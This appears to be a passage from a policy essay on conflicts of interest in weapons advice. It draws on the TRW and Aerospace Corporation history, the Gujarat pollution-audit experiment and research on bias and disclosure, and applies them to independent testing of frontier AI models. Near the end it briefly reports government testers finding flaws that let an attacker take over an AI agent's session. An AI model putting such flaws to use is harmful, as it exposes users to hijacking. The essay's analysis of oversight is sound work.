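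The objection is that the company suffers only part of the harm when something goes wrong. If Calder's seeker misses, the group may lose a contract, but a ship's crew may die. A lab whose model helps someone attack a hospital's computers may lose customers and face lawsuits, but the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. The lab also bears the full burden of delay if it finds a serious fault just before a release.

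Supporters could reply that contracts and liability law can shift more of the cost back to the company, and that rivals will expose what it hides. Rivals in AI can do some of this, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's models and published the results. But both labs had to agree to the tests, and a competitor has its own stake in the findings. A losing bidder who protests to GAO also has a stake, but the protest is decided by GAO, which has nothing to sell.

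## What happened when advisers and builders were separated

Opponents of a strict bar expect that the Pentagon would lose its best advice. Advisers and builders have separated on a large scale twice, first in the missile program of the 1950s and again after 2009. Both times, many of the engineers moved with the work, so the government did not suddenly lose its advisers. It is much harder to tell whether their advice got worse over the following years.

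### Why the Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge

Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge led the work on guided missiles at Hughes Aircraft until September 1953, when they left to start their own company. Thompson Products, which made parts for cars and aircraft, financed the company and took 49 percent of the stock, according to Hromas (2008), in *The Legacy of TRW and Space Park*. The founders meant to sell electronics, but Ramo (1999), in *NASA Oral History*, recalled that within a week the Secretary of the Air Force called them in to hear alarming intelligence that the Soviet Union was well along on an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear bomb from one continent to another.

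Both men joined a committee that studied whether the United States could build one too, chaired by the mathematician John von Neumann. In February 1954 the committee reported that the country could do so by 1960, and that a new group of unusually able scientists and engineers should direct the whole program. The Air Force gave that job to Ramo and Wooldridge's company. Today GAO might call this a "biased ground rules" conflict, because the two men had helped define work that their own firm then received. That doesn't show that they slanted the recommendation, which came from the whole committee.

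The obvious alternative was an aircraft manufacturer such as Convair, which already had a small contract to study an ICBM. According to an August 1954 message reproduced in a management review for the Air Force (1960), the service decided against this because the established aircraft companies were busy with other projects and it expected them to have trouble attracting top scientists. It also expected Ramo-Wooldridge to be more objective, because the company was new and had no missile to sell.

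The Air Force made Ramo-Wooldridge ineligible to develop or produce the missile "or any of its components". This was stricter than today's bar, which exempts smaller subcontracts. The Air Force also limited the company's role in choosing suppliers. Ramo-Wooldridge staff gave technical advice on proposals but did not sit on the committees that evaluated them, according to Air Force/Space Digest (1964).

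The Atlas and Thor missiles had both flown successfully by the end of 1957, well ahead of the committee's forecast. The 1960 review concluded that the arrangement had "worked extremely well", in both speed and technical quality.

This is decent evidence that an adviser can give good advice without a factory, but two things weaken it. The program had the nation's highest priority from 1955, with generous funding and a short chain of command, which would have helped any adviser, though the haste also contributed to test failures and cost overruns. Ramo and Wooldridge had also only just left a company that built guided missiles, so their knowledge of manufacturing was fresh. Their success is weak evidence of how an adviser would do after twenty years away from a factory.

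### How the adviser became part of a manufacturer

The ban applied to Ramo-Wooldridge but not to its main investor, Thompson Products, according to *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress.

This mattered more after October 1958, when the two companies merged to form Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, later called TRW. The unit that advised on missiles, Space Technology Laboratories (STL), became a separate subsidiary with its own board under a retired general, Jimmy Doolittle. STL still had access to the Air Force's plans and other contractors' proprietary data, and it now belonged to a company that made aircraft parts, which put it in much the same position as Calder.

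Under the Pentagon's present rule, TRW would have been an affiliate of STL, and the bar would have applied to both. Before the merger, it would have been less clear whether Thompson was an affiliate, because it owned 49 percent of Ramo-Wooldridge but the founders held the other 51 percent and probably had control. The same question applies to Meta, which has a 49 percent stake in Scale AI.

The ban also covered only ICBM hardware, and the company already wanted to build spacecraft. Its missile work was good preparation for selling them, because a rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent can also put a slightly lighter load into orbit. Ramo said that before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he had his board's approval to acquire land and start building facilities to manufacture spacecraft. A year later NASA launched Pioneer 1, which STL had built.

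Rival companies complained that TRW's advisory role gave it unfair access to their technology. They also had reason to worry about its size. Ramo-Wooldridge had grown from 18 employees in 1953 to 3,269 in 1957, about 60 percent of them working on ballistic missiles. The Air Force review reported widespread concern that STL could become an "arsenal", an in-house weapons developer that would take work from private industry.

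Committees in both houses of Congress investigated between 1957 and 1959. In September 1959 a House subcommittee recommended turning STL into a nonprofit.

### The Aerospace Corporation

In 1957 the Air Force gave Melpar, which made test equipment for the military, a contract to run an office that would study future weapons. Melpar had bought the engineering firm that previously did this work, and it tried to keep those people physically and organizationally separate from the rest of the company. Other companies and part of the Air Force didn't trust the separation and objected, so in July 1958 the core of the office's staff moved to a new nonprofit called ANSER. The Office of Technology Assessment describes only a potential conflict of interest and doesn't report any biased advice.

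TRW did not want to give up STL, so the Air Force could not simply convert it. The review committee, which included the aviator Charles Lindbergh, suggested what a replacement should do. It thought the Air Force would need outside help with four tasks for the foreseeable future:

- planning ahead and evaluating new ideas;
- sketching the initial design of a system;
- evaluating contractors' proposals;
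- monitoring their progress.

The committee wanted this help to come from an organization that did not compete with industry, even for experimental systems. That would have been a wider separation than section 207 of the 2009 act requires, since section 207 still lets an adviser build weapons for other programs. The committee expected competing companies to eventually take over the detailed direction of individual projects.

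At least three committee members agreed with a comment warning that urgent missile projects could not stand a "major unsettling change", and that the Air Force should not rush STL's engineers into choosing between the two employers. They were worried about losing experts in the move, not about whether independent experts could do the work.

The Aerospace Corporation opened in June 1960 as a California nonprofit with an Air Force contract. It had 15 employees after one month and more than 1,700 after six. The Office of Technology Assessment says that 75 percent of its staff came from STL, which would be roughly 1,300 people at six months. Hromas says that 1,700 of STL's 3,680 employees transferred. The estimates differ, but both suggest that at least a third of STL's employees moved.

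Aerospace also gave STL a subcontract to continue the work during the changeover. So the Air Force kept much of its expertise by moving experts to a new employer and keeping the old adviser on temporarily. That required money, including a $5 million advance, and engineers willing to change employers.

The separation was also incomplete. The Air Force kept one adviser that built nothing, but TRW also continued to advise on ICBMs and remained barred only from making their hardware. STL was free to bid for satellites and went on to build many, including the Defense Support Program satellites that watch for missile launches.

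Even the second arrangement ended. Northrop Grumman, a large weapons maker, bought TRW in 2002 and won the contract to develop the Air Force's next ICBM, the Sentinel, in 2020.

### What FFRDCs give up, and what they still depend on

Aerospace became one of the best-known federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a type of adviser that section 207 names. The Pentagon has set up more than 70 of these centers since the Second World War, with as many as 43 operating at once in the early 1960s. The Department of Defense's web page *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* now lists ten.

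According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a center agrees not to make a profit, compete for federal work, serve commercial clients, manufacture products or take over the Pentagon's own functions. In return, it gets a long-term relationship with its sponsor and unusual access to data, including companies' trade secrets. The sponsor is supposed to use it only for work that ordinary contractors can't do as effectively.

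Some of these terms help a center maintain its expertise. A center with steady work can keep a team of radar experts together, while a company that has to win its contract again every few years may lose the team when it loses the contract. Rival manufacturers also have less reason to fear showing their designs to a center that doesn't sell products. The center may therefore see more of the industry's technology than any one manufacturer's engineers do, although it doesn't get the experience of building things itself.

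A common complaint about the centers is their cost. Congress and the Pentagon wanted them partly because civil-service pay was too low to attract good scientists, so they intended the centers to pay more. In the late 1950s, staff from one center earned more than the government employees who worked beside them in identical jobs. A House committee complained in 1961 that using nonprofits was largely a "subterfuge" to get around the government's salary limits. It thought Aerospace paid too much and planned to hire too many people.

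It is less clear whether the centers are poor value. The Office of Technology Assessment noted criticism that many were unproductive, but called it "not well documented". An outside contractor with equally good engineers might cost as much. The comparison would also have to include what a biased adviser could cost the Pentagon, which nobody knows in advance.

Congress responded by capping Aerospace's budget in 1961, and it later capped total spending on the centers. The Software Engineering Institute, another center, had a separate limit of 250 full-time technical staff in 1995. After a further investigation of Aerospace, Congress required the company to get congressional approval before buying buildings or land. When Aerospace needed a new building in the 1970s, approval took two years.

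These limits control growth, which was one of the main complaints about STL, but they also mean a center can't always expand when a program needs more advice. If the Navy wanted an FFRDC to replace Calder on its missile, it would first have to find room under the spending ceiling. Commercial advisers will therefore still do a lot of this work, however well the centers perform.

The most serious weakness is that the adviser depends on its sponsor. In 1994 Aerospace received $363 million of its $379 million in revenue from the Pentagon. An adviser in that position has a strong reason not to annoy its sponsor, even though it has no product to promote.

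Two incidents from 1961 show how a sponsor can use this power. RAND, a research center that worked mainly for the Air Force, did not support the service's position on the B-70 bomber. Its budget for that year was initially cut in half, to $7 million, although the Pentagon restored the money before the budget reached Congress. The Army went further with its own center, the Operations Research Office. It wanted the director removed, but Johns Hopkins University, which ran the center, refused. The Army and the university then ended the contract, and the Army moved the staff to a new organization, the Research Analysis Corporation.

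A center can protect itself by finding more sponsors, as RAND did. Perhaps 900 RAND employees worked on Air Force projects in 1963, but only about 400 did ten years later. The Air Force disliked this because it thought RAND's work for others had damaged their confidential relationship.

FFRDCs therefore solve the problem that section 207 addresses, but they may still be reluctant to disagree with the agency they advise. Aerospace, for example, has no reason to prefer infrared seekers to radar seekers. But if the Air Force badly wants a particular missile, Aerospace may find it uncomfortable to say that the missile is a bad idea.

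### The sales and spin-offs of 2009 to 2013

The second separation involved ordinary companies and happened mostly through the stock market and private investors. Between 2009 and 2013, four large defense contractors sold or split off businesses that did advisory and technical work.

| Original owner | Business | Separation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman | TASC | Sold, December 2009 | $1.65 billion |
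| Lockheed Martin | Most of Enterprise Integration Group | Sold, November 2010 | $815 million |
| L-3 | Engility | Spun off to shareholders, July 2012 | None |
| SAIC | New SAIC, with the old company renamed Leidos | Split, September 2013 | None |

In November 2009, Northrop Grumman announced that it was selling TASC to investment firms led by General Atlantic and KKR. It said it wanted to align itself quickly with the government's new standards on organizational conflicts of interest. Lockheed Martin gave a similar reason for its own sale, citing the government's growing concern about perceived conflicts.

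The 2009 act must have influenced both decisions, but the Pentagon's rule can't have caused them directly. Both companies acted on what they expected the government to do. Northrop Grumman announced its sale five months before the draft rule appeared, and Lockheed Martin completed its sale a month before the final rule.

Agencies' own policies probably mattered too, since some Pentagon offices were already making companies choose between advising and building, as CODSIA had complained. TASC and the Lockheed business also did much of their work for intelligence agencies. Section 207 would not have covered some of that work, because the legal definition of a major defense acquisition program excludes highly sensitive classified programs. An intelligence agency could still refuse to hire an adviser owned by a satellite maker.

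The two later separations had more mixed causes. L-3 and SAIC both said that splitting would free their businesses from conflicts of interest, but they also wanted lower overhead and a clearer focus. Congress had passed the Budget Control Act in August 2011, which limited military spending, and agencies were pressing service contractors to cut their prices. A company that sells engineers' time has trouble competing on price if its prices must also cover a large manufacturer's overhead. L-3 and SAIC might well have split without section 207, though perhaps not in the same way or at the same time.

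The Department of Defense gave the law some credit for corporate divestitures in a 2023 filing about the rule's paperwork. It said "many companies" had sold divisions since the act passed because owning them could have barred the companies from later work on a program. The filing doesn't name any companies or separate the law's effect from other causes, so it adds little to what the companies themselves said.

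These sales weaken one argument for a generous exception, that too few advisers were free of conflicts. In December 2010 the Department of Defense warned that many or all advisers might have conflicts, but by then TASC had been outside Northrop Grumman for a year and the Lockheed business had just become independent. Investors had paid almost $2.5 billion for the two, evidently because they thought firms could make money from advice without also building weapon systems. There may still have been too few independent specialists in some fields, but the supply was growing even before the rule took effect.

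The sales don't show that independence improved the advice. TASC's engineers were largely the same people before and after the December 2009 sale. The sale removed their employer's interest in Northrop Grumman's products, but any preference the engineers had for a familiar technology could have lasted for years.

### Where the advisers went next

Most of these businesses soon changed hands again. Engility bought TASC in February 2015 for about $1.1 billion, which put the former advisory arms of L-3 and Northrop Grumman in one company. The new SAIC then bought Engility in January 2019 for about $2.5 billion, including debt, so three of the four separated businesses ended up together.

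SAIC mainly sells services, so its purchase of TASC did not return TASC's engineers to a traditional weapons maker. But services companies sometimes compete to build weapons too. In 2015 the Marine Corps chose SAIC and BAE Systems to build competing prototypes of an amphibious armored vehicle. SAIC lost in 2018. If it had won, TASC's buyer would have been the prime contractor on a major weapons program.

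The private equity firm Veritas Capital bought the former Lockheed business and renamed it the SI Organization, then Vencore. In 2018 Vencore became part of Perspecta, a larger technology contractor. Peraton, another Veritas company, bought Perspecta in 2021 for $7.1 billion. That same year Veritas and a partner bought Cubic, which makes military training and communications equipment.

Private equity ownership makes conflicts harder to notice, because an adviser and a manufacturer with the same owner may have different names, managers and headquarters. The Pentagon's rule still covers such affiliates, but a contracting officer would have to find out what else the adviser's owner controls. Private equity firms also buy and sell companies often, so those holdings could change during a long contract.

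Leidos moved furthest back toward building. In 2020 it paid about $1.65 billion for Dynetics, which had an Army contract to produce the gliding warheads for a hypersonic missile. Leidos still provides technical services to the government, so one corporate group again sells both engineering support and weapons hardware.

The separation only partly lasted. None of the four businesses went back to its original owner, and most of the former TASC and Lockheed engineers probably still work for companies that don't build missiles or aircraft. But section 207 doesn't forbid mergers, so a company can own both advisers and builders as long as it keeps them on different programs or gets an exception.

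The mergers also created conflicts outside the 2009 law's main focus. A company that advises an agency on its computer networks may also run some of them, and could end up assessing its own work. Most of these contracts don't involve a major weapons program, so only the general rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation apply to them.

### How often companies ask for an exception

The number of mitigation plans bidders submit is a rough guide to demand for the exception. Federal law requires the Pentagon to estimate this number when it seeks approval for the paperwork.

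| Year of estimate | Companies | Plans per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 150 | 750 |
| 2013 | 25 | 75 |
| 2016 | 22 | 67 |
| 2020 | 20 | 60 |
| 2023 | 20 | 60 |
| 2026 | 20 | 60 |

The first figure is unreliable, so the drop after 2010 may not mean that companies quickly stopped asking. In its original filing, the Department of Defense assumed 150 advisory contracts a year, four bids for each, and a plan with 40 percent of the bids, which makes 240 plans. The filing gives 2,304 in its text and 750 in its table, with no explanation for either.

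The later figures are at least consistent. The Department of Defense based its 2016 estimate on 112 major and potential major programs, assuming one advisory contract per program each year, four bids per contract and a plan with 15 percent of the bids. By 2023 it assumed 100 programs, which gives 60 plans a year. Federal Register (2020) lists the same total for 2020, and in June 2026 the department proposed keeping it for another three years.

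These figures are estimates rather than counts. The department acknowledged that "definitive information is not available" and relied on the judgment of its own experts. The fall from 67 to 60 reflects fewer programs, not a change in how often companies ask. The drop from 40 to 15 percent is also a judgment, and the department explained it partly by pointing to the divestitures, so citing it as evidence that the divestitures reduced conflicts would be circular.

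The estimates suggest an upper limit on exceptions, which only winning bidders can receive. If each contract attracts four bidders, and bidders with mitigation plans win as often as the rest, about 15 of the 60 plans would come from winners. That would mean up to 15 exceptions a year across roughly 100 programs. The real number might be far lower, because an official may reject a plan or a company may accept the bar after all.

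The filings don't report how many exceptions officials granted, and according to the 2023 filing, the department will not publish the results of the collection. The most important question about the exception, how strictly officials apply it, therefore remains open. Two approvals a year would mean a strict bar, but if officials approve nearly every winner that asks, a company with a factory can usually keep both roles by writing a plan.

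The short review time is a small reason for concern. The department expects a company to spend 40 hours preparing a plan and the government to spend eight hours reviewing it, at a mid-level civil servant's pay. That may be enough to check that a plan names separate offices and managers, but it isn't much time to judge whether Calder's engineers could be fair about their sister company's seeker. The estimate doesn't include separate time for the head of the contracting activity.

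The Pentagon could have collected better evidence from the start. One respondent to the 2010 draft suggested treating the rule for major programs as a pilot and evaluating the results before extending it, because the policy could reshape the industry. After limiting the rule to major programs, the department called the suggestion moot and did not commit to evaluating those programs.

None of these figures measures the quality of the advice. A study could take advisory firms that a manufacturer sold, such as TASC, and compare their cost estimates from before and after the sale with what the weapons eventually cost. It would also need a comparison group of advisory firms whose ownership had not changed, because budgets and technology were changing at the same time. Advice on requirements would be harder to study this way.

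## Whether a financial stake changes an adviser's findings

The history of TRW and TASC can't settle whether a stake in the outcome distorts advice, but researchers have tested this in other fields, including pollution audits, accounting and credit ratings. Their results mostly support the bar's first assumption, that a stake distorts advice. The evidence is more mixed for the second assumption, that safeguards can't fully correct the bias. In one large field experiment, strong checks removed most of the false reports, but those reports concerned something that a second person could measure again.

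### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The formal safeguards were that auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

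For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned about half to the new system for two years from 2009, and the rest kept the old one.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
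|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees ($900) on average |
| Surprise rechecks | None announced; the researchers sampled some plants near the end for comparison | A random 20 percent of readings, as the auditors knew |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

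The difference in price matters because a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and many auditors couldn't have afforded to take all the samples at the ordinary price. They presumably made some of the numbers up.

Technicians from engineering colleges did the rechecks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots with the same methods. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned the highest rate, and the least accurate quarter earned the lowest.

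Near the end of the second year, the researchers compared the two groups. In the ordinary system, the technicians found 56 percent of readings within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported almost 85 percent within it. The gap was widest for airborne particles. Auditors reported 93 percent of plants within the limit, most of them just under it, while the technicians found 59 percent over it.

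In the reformed system, the overall gap between the auditors and the technicians shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5, so false reports fell by about 80 percent. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors still placed 39 percent of particle readings just under the limit, while the technicians found only 14 percent there.

Some of the gap in the ordinary system may have arisen without dishonesty by the auditors, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day. The technicians arrived unannounced. But plants in the reformed system knew the audit dates too, so this can't easily explain the difference between the groups. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for that, false reports still fell by 19 percentage points.

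In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the ordinary group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Water pollution clearly fell, but the change in air pollution was small and could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the result, and capping their readings cuts the estimate by a third to almost a half.

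The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk of penalties from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where pollution was just over the limit.

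### Separation and monitoring in the Gujarat reform

Two parts of the reform resemble separation. Random assignment kept plants from choosing lenient auditors or firing strict ones, and the central fund meant that auditors' fees didn't depend on pleasing the plant. The rechecks and the accuracy bonus are forms of monitoring. Auditors kept their discretion but stood to earn less if they abused it.

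The experiment tested these changes as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is some weaker evidence that the monitoring helped. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the reformed plants just as the bonus began, but not at the other plants. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a plant rechecked also reported more accurately under the ordinary system, apparently because they realized that someone might check them there too.

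Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If auditors face rechecks but still depend on plants to rehire them, they still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the regulator assigns auditors but pays them too little, they can't afford to take samples. If it pays them well but doesn't check their work, they can keep the money without doing the work. On this reasoning, supporters of a strict bar and supporters of mitigation can each cite about half of the reform in their favor.

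The comparison with section 207 is also limited because the Gujarat auditors in the ordinary system were already separate companies from the plants they audited. A bar on affiliates would not have affected them, and they still misreported on a large scale because the plants hired and paid them. Calder gets its fee from the Navy, so the Gujarat result is better evidence about an AI auditor that depends on a lab's fees than about a weapons adviser.

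The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warned that two years might be too short to see technicians start colluding with auditors. Gujarat has since adopted much of the package. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the new rules require random assignment of auditors and checks on their work. Since 2015 software has made the assignments, and plants still pay for the audits but can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fixed price.

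### Can people correct for the side they are on?

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their numbers were false, but defenders of Calder's engineers would say that the engineers are honest and would give the Navy fair advice if it asked. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether an honest effort to be fair is enough.

The first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the second.

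That is a modest difference, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, differed in the same direction but not by a statistically significant amount. But the only pressure on these auditors was a sentence telling them whom they worked for. They also had reason to be on guard against bias, because the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

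In the second experiment, 112 people recruited around two Pittsburgh universities negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter their own valuations, which the clients never saw. Agents earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the professors' figure, so they could gain from these valuations only by being accurate.

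The sellers' agents still put the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors'.

The structure of the agents' main pay made no significant difference. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for future business from the client. With only 56 agents across the three arrangements, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. It does show that a flat fee did not make the agents impartial.

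In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents again favored their own side, with valuations of $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who had chatted with their client did not differ significantly from those who had never met theirs. More than half bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation, but only a quarter were.

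These results count against CODSIA's suggestion of rewarding each part of a company for serving its own customer. If Calder paid its engineers for accurate advice, they might sincerely try to be accurate and still favor infrared. The results also complicate the case for the bar, because the agents on flat fees took their client's side even though their pay didn't depend on the sale price. An adviser that manufactures nothing may likewise lean toward whatever the program office wants.

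Three dollars is a small reward, and the agents were mostly young people with no professional reputation to protect. An engineer who expects to work on missiles for thirty years may try harder. The first study found the same effect in experienced auditors, which suggests that expertise doesn't remove it, although the auditors' answers had no real consequences either.

Attempts to replicate related experiments have had mixed results. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated a 1995 experiment in which people who knew their side in a legal dispute interpreted the facts in their own favor and settled less often, and it found largely the same results. In a 2015 corruption game by Di Tella and colleagues, players with more power to take from others came to believe that more of those others had acted unfairly, which gave them an excuse for taking. A replication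 that changed some details of the design found no such self-serving beliefs. People may therefore interpret facts in their side's favor more reliably than they invent excuses for selfishness, though one failed replication is weak evidence for that difference.

### Whether disclosure makes advice better or worse

The Pentagon's 2010 draft included a less burdensome safeguard, requiring advisers to disclose their conflicts so that clients could allow for them. Disclosure made the advice worse in the best-known experiments on its effects.

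Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005) argued that clients don't discount biased advice enough, and that warning them of the bias can make an adviser feel free to exaggerate. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. In the first experiment, 147 students guessed the value of jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Their clients saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses.

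Some advisers also earned more when their client guessed accurately. Others earned more when their client guessed too high, and only some of those clients learned this.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Client's average guess | Client's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

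The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised the biased advisers' estimates by $4, and clients corrected for only about $2.50 of the increase. Clients also earned less when they knew about the conflict, $1.25 a round compared with $1.59 when they didn't, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Everyone in the first experiment tended to underestimate what the jars held, so inflated advice sometimes brought clients closer to the truth. Cain and the same coauthors therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four real houses, which people judged more accurately. On average, advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested $255,000.

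The house-price study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, has held up in part, with stronger evidence for disclosure's effect on advisers than for its effect on the people they advise. FORRT's replication database lists one repeat of the study, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and counts it as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. But as in the original study, Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made clients less accurate or led them to discount the advice more. Sah found harm to clients only after pooling their earnings from the two studies.

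Other experiments have found that disclosure can help. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, but increased bias when they thought the norm was self-interest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss two other favorable results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when clients learned how earlier advice had turned out and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice.

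Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. The advisers knew a narrow range that contained the right answer, so any figure outside it was a lie, and in Church and Kuang's experiment the punishment never missed a guilty adviser. Cain was defending earlier work, but the objection applies well to weapons advice, because it is rarely possible to prove that an adviser who slanted a requirement was lying.

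A Navy contracting officer who learns of a conflict can hire a second adviser or give the work to someone else, whereas the students who acted as clients in these experiments could only adjust their guesses. Disclosure is more useful when it leads to a step like that than when it only warns the reader.

### Ratings that the issuer pays for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarized by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams that assessed bundled loans at a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team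 that issued them, and the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades.

The comparison within one agency suggests that two units under one owner can reach different judgments, which is relevant to the debate over firewalls. It also suggests that the agency didn't fully use the better judgment available to it. Calder's group could have the same problem if its most independent engineers had no say in the final recommendation.

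Stock analysts at investment banks face a similar conflict because the companies they rate may also be the bank's clients. Cain cites figures showing that "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and 50 to 1 by the end of the decade. Enron paid investment banks $323 million in underwriting fees between 1986 and 2001, and 11 of the 16 analysts who followed the company rated its stock a "buy" or "strong buy" less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy.

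These numbers are striking, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment. Share prices rose for most of the 1990s, which would have made anyone more optimistic, and Enron's false accounts could have fooled an independent analyst too. The credit rating studies are more convincing because they compare judgments of the same companies or securities. But nobody assigned the payment models at random, so the two agencies may have differed in other ways.

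### From pollution readings to missiles and AI models

The Gujarat method would suit Calder's scoring of missile tests. The Navy could have another engineer recheck a random fifth of the disputed shots and base part of Calder's pay on how often the two scores matched. Calder would then risk losing pay if it excused a miss because its sister company made the seeker.

Rechecking is much less useful for advice on requirements. The regulator in Gujarat had already chosen which pollutants to measure and set their limits, so auditors only had to report the readings. An adviser to the Navy helps decide whether performance in fog matters more than quiet operation, and a second engineer's disagreement would not by itself show that the choice was biased. Gujarat's auditors also recommended ways for plants to control pollution, which is closer to what Calder does, but the experiment evaluated only their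 readings.

It also matters whether the bias is deliberate or sincere. Paying for accuracy seems to have worked on auditors who could have reported the truth all along, but it did not produce impartial valuations from the agents in Moore and colleagues' study, who apparently believed their own figures. Calder's engineers are more likely to be sincerely biased than to invent test results, so monitoring would probably help the Navy less than it helped Gujarat.

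Tests of AI models fall somewhere between the two. A second team can run the same questions on the same version of a model, which is far cheaper than firing another missile. The repeat could reveal that the first team made little effort, but only if the second team is free to try harder. Gujarat's technicians deliberately copied the auditors' methods, but two AI teams that use the same weak method could agree and both be wrong.

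Rechecks also can't show whether a lab tested for the right dangers or set a sensible passing score. Those choices resemble Calder's requirements, and a lab has a stake in them when it is testing its own model. Having outsiders choose the tests would address that conflict of interest more directly than auditing the scores.

Random assignment would be harder to copy for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more wanted to join than the reformed system needed. An evaluator of frontier models may need months to learn a lab's systems, and a new evaluator each year would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work such as financial audits. Longer assignments would let evaluators learn a lab's systems without depending on the lab to rehire them, but evaluators might become more sympathetic to the lab the longer they stayed.

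## Whether anyone outside the frontier labs can assess their models

Separating advisers from builders works only if capable advisers remain. When the Air Force wanted a missile adviser that built nothing, it set up the Aerospace Corporation and staffed it largely with TRW's engineers. Frontier AI already has several organizations that test the leading models without building rival ones. In 2026 they found problems at both Anthropic and OpenAI that the companies had not reported. But most are small, and the labs usually set the terms of any inside access.

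### Government institutes and national laboratories

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in public funding. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years, testing what they could do in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology.

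Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. In July 2025 its staff found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and showed that an attacker could use them to take over a session. OpenAI, which reported this itself, fixed the flaws within one business day.

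Both institutes have relied on voluntary agreements to see models before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed both among the outsiders it had worked with and said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the version it was about to release.

The Energy Department's national laboratories have classified information that no AI company is allowed to see. Someone may have to check a model's answer about nuclear weapons against that information to judge whether the answer is dangerous. Anthropic has worked on this since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories. In 2025 they announced a jointly developed filter that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

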